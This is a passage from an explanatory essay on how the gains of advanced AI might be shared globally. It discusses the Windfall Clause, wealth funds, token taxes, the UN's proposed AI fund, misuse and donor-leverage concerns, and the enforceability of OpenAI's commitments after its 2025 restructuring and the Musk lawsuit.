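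The clause's low cost is also central to O'Keefe and colleagues' legal argument. American courts usually allow directors to give company money away if this could plausibly help the company. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options, which may be worth little when a company grants them but billions later. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that eventually brought him more than $5 billion.

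Signing becomes much more expensive as large profits become more likely and closer. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of reaching the 5 per cent outcome in ten years and staying there, the promise would cost about $41 billion today at the same discount rate. Shareholders could fairly ask what they would get in return. An early promise is cheap mainly because companies don't expect to have to pay, so the best time to get signatures may already have passed.

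In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues found that OpenAI was the only company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold. OpenAI capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit. It was reportedly already planning to abandon this arrangement, and it dropped the cap later that year. Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, which lets it weigh a public purpose against profit but doesn't require it to give any profit away. Its co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. That could be an enormous sum, but the pledge is personal and doesn't bind the company's other shareholders.

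### Do the companies' plans reach anyone abroad?

AI companies now put more emphasis on what governments should do. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper's proposals include trials of a four-day week, higher taxes on investment gains for top earners and new taxes on automated labour, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. The proposal most relevant to a universal standard is a public wealth fund, which would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI warns that the gains from AI could otherwise be concentrated in a few companies, including OpenAI itself.

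The paper doesn't specify where the fund's money would come from, as Nicastro (2026) points out in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He also argues that higher taxes on companies and investors would reduce innovation, and that governments can't be trusted with more capital when American state and local pension plans are $1.48 trillion in debt. The pension comparison is weak, because those plans promised fixed pensions without setting enough aside, whereas a wealth fund can pay out only what it earns. But politicians could still use the fund to support favoured companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, distinguishes government-owned funds from "universal basic capital", under which the government gives people assets of their own. Personal ownership would make political interference harder, though people might sell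 their shares cheaply unless the law stopped them.

Either method could work well inside a rich country without helping anyone outside it. Suppose an American fund owned $1 trillion of shares and paid out 4 per cent a year. That $40 billion would come to about $118 each if it were split among 340 million Americans, or only $5 each if it were split among everyone in the world. OpenAI writes that solutions "must ultimately be global", yet its proposed fund is for citizens and most of its paper is about the United States.

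Google DeepMind researchers Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate a wider range of policies, eleven in all, in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. They judge each policy by its effects on people's agency and democratic power, its effects on their welfare and resilience, whether it would hold up in different scenarios, and how feasible it is. These criteria are sensible for a government planning for its own workers, but none is specifically about people in other countries. A policy could do well on all four and still leave a shirtmaker in Bangladesh unemployed.

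*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, assesses 24 policies with an automated method and favours a negative income tax. Under this policy, the government pays people whose income falls below a certain level. For example, it might pay half the difference between a person's income and $20,000, so someone with no income would get $10,000 and someone earning $12,000 would get $4,000. This could protect displaced workers in a rich country. In Malawi, it could do little more than move money between Malawians, because there would be few large AI profits to tax.

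A tax on AI use would help with part of that problem. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on using AI models, applied at the point of sale. A country could then tax AI use within its borders even if the company and its computers were abroad. If Kenyans spent $200 million a year on AI, a 10 per cent surcharge would raise up to $20 million, or about 35 cents per Kenyan. But the company might pass the tax on to its Kenyan customers. The tax would also help the poorest countries much less than those with many paying users, because a country where almost nobody could afford AI would raise almost nothing.

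### What happened to the UN's global fund?

A global fund could reach the countries that national plans leave out. Dennis and colleagues suggest that AI companies and leading states pool money for development projects and infrastructure. Alternatively, the fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. It would then have more to pay out when those companies did well, which might also be when other people's jobs were most at risk.

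The United Nations has pursued a smaller version. Its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in September 2024. That month, governments used the Global Digital Compact to ask the UN secretary-general to propose voluntary ways to finance AI skills and capacity in developing countries. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. The $3 billion was then still a target for governments and companies to meet.

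Three billion dollars is less than 40 cents for each person in the world, and about 0.3 per cent of what the company in the Windfall Clause example would owe in one year. It could do a lot of good if it paid for things that markets neglect, such as speech data for small African languages. But a voluntary fund of this size is a development programme and can't replace the incomes of people who lose their work to AGI. A government or company that contributed to it would meet only a small part of any duty to benefit everyone.

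### Could sharing put dangerous tools in more hands?

The strongest reason not to share AI is that some people would use it to hurt others. A system that helps biologists design medicines might also help someone design a virus. If a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back after discovering a danger. Dennis and colleagues think the harm from some kinds of sharing could outweigh all the benefits, and poorer countries might suffer most from an epidemic or cyberattack because they have fewer resources to respond.

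This is a serious objection to publishing the most capable models, but a much weaker one to sharing in general. A company can instead let people use a model through its own computers, where it can monitor requests and refuse dangerous ones. It can also share a narrower tool, such as software that reads chest X-rays, which would be of little use to a terrorist. Sharing cash spreads no dangerous capability unless someone spends it on building one. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and tools for health, farming and public services, which carry much less risk.

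The safest ways to share AI also tend to give recipients the least control. If a clinic uses a model on an American company's computers, the company can stop a patient from misusing it, but it can also cut off the whole clinic. Nobody can cut off a clinic that runs a published model on its own computers, but nobody can easily stop someone from misusing that model either. A reasonable compromise would be to publish older models once they had proved safe and offer newer ones as a monitored service. Clinics that lost the service could then still run a published model, though it might be a year or two out of date.

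### Could donors use sharing to control people?

Dennis and colleagues warn that a government could threaten to cut off AI that another country's public services rely on, much like the company in the hospital example. A powerful state could even restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then present easing some of the restrictions as generosity.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing to become another form of competition between the United States and China. They point out that earlier schemes have rarely reduced imbalances of power. In global health, for example, poorer countries have provided genetic material for research in richer ones, but usually haven't received a fair share of the resulting products, such as pandemic medicines. They suggest that countries with more leverage should negotiate harder. India, for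 example, could use its huge market to demand both advanced AI and what it needs to build its own.

Bargaining might work for India, but it offers little to a small country with few customers. It also fits badly with the idea that everyone has a claim to benefit. If a farmer is entitled to a share, it is hard to see why her share should depend on how her government votes at the United Nations. She didn't choose its foreign policy and may not have chosen the government.

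Some conditions are easier to defend. A donor can reasonably require a laboratory that receives a dangerous model to protect it from thieves, because this reduces a risk the gift creates. Requiring the laboratory's government to ban a competitor's chips has much more to do with the donor's interests. Donors can also give up some of their power in advance. If a company puts shares into an independent trust, it can't threaten to withdraw the dividends as it could a promised yearly donation.

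### What if the leading states refuse?

The governments best able to share AI may be the least willing to. They see advanced chips and models as military assets, and their voters usually want public money spent at home. The United States told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. It has also sharply cut foreign aid, with the effects on HIV programmes described earlier.

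Dennis and colleagues reply that sharing can serve a state's own interests. Countries that build their public services on American technology become long-term customers of American companies, and a state can offer benefits in return for cooperation on safety. The reply is plausible, but a government acting out of self-interest won't give much help to countries with few customers and little strategic importance. It might, for example, build data centres in Indonesia and do nothing for Chad.

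If a government refuses to cooperate, a company still has a duty to do what it can. Export controls may stop the company from sending chips to a country, but they usually don't stop it from paying for vaccines there. They therefore give it a good excuse for withholding some technology, but not for sharing nothing. If governments did cooperate, they could raise far more money than companies are likely to give voluntarily, so a company that took the standard seriously would also support taxes and aid that cost it money. Lobbying against them would be hard to reconcile with a promise to benefit everyone.

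### Can anyone enforce a promise to humanity?

Someone else has to enforce a company's promise to benefit everyone, because eight billion people can't practically sue the company for breaking it. OpenAI is the best test because it began as a charity, and charities have a legal duty to use their assets for their stated purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce that duty on the public's behalf, and ordinary members of the public usually can't. OpenAI's Charter mentions a duty to humanity, but this is a statement of an ideal and doesn't give people a right to sue.

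When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to block the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the non-profit can block the release of any model it considers unsafe.

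These conditions give officials some power over how OpenAI handles danger. The main conditions have much less effect on who benefits, because they do not require the company or foundation to give a set amount to people outside the United States, or to anyone in particular. A charity that spent all its money on medical research in Boston could still fulfill its legal purpose, even if the results never reached a village clinic.

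The restructuring also changed how much the non-profit could receive. Under the old arrangement, it would have received everything above investors' capped returns. Suppose those returns would have added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI's value reached $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion, compared with $2.6 trillion from a 26 per cent stake. If OpenAI were worth only $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old arrangement, compared with $260 billion under the new one. On these figures, the change helps the non-profit if OpenAI's value stays below about $1.35 trillion and hurts it above that. The non-profit also has a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would recover some of the difference. Even so, the old cap protected the public better if AGI made the company extremely rich, which is the case the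 cap was meant for.

Delaware law adds little protection for outsiders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, not the people the company is supposed to benefit.

Elon Musk's lawsuit, described earlier, might have clarified what OpenAI's original promise required. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and send more than $130 billion to the non-profit, as Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no commitment to remain a non-profit and that its mission hadn't changed. Two law professors testified that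 they saw no problem with the profit-making arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and jurors heard that the arm had generated around $200 billion for the non-profit.

The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury found that he had missed both deadlines. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, 18 May 2026, and dismissed his claims. The verdict form covered only the time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case shows how hard enforcement can be, even for a very rich donor with a personal connection to the charity.

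A company that wanted to bind itself could write a much more specific promise. It could give shares to an independent trust, name the people the trust must pay, and let an outside body sue if the trustees failed to pay them. CBS News gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, so 5 per cent of its shares would be worth about $43 billion. A trust that paid out 5 per cent of that each year could send each of the 800 million poorest people $2.66 a year. A court could enforce those payments, but the company would have to give far more to benefit those people significantly.
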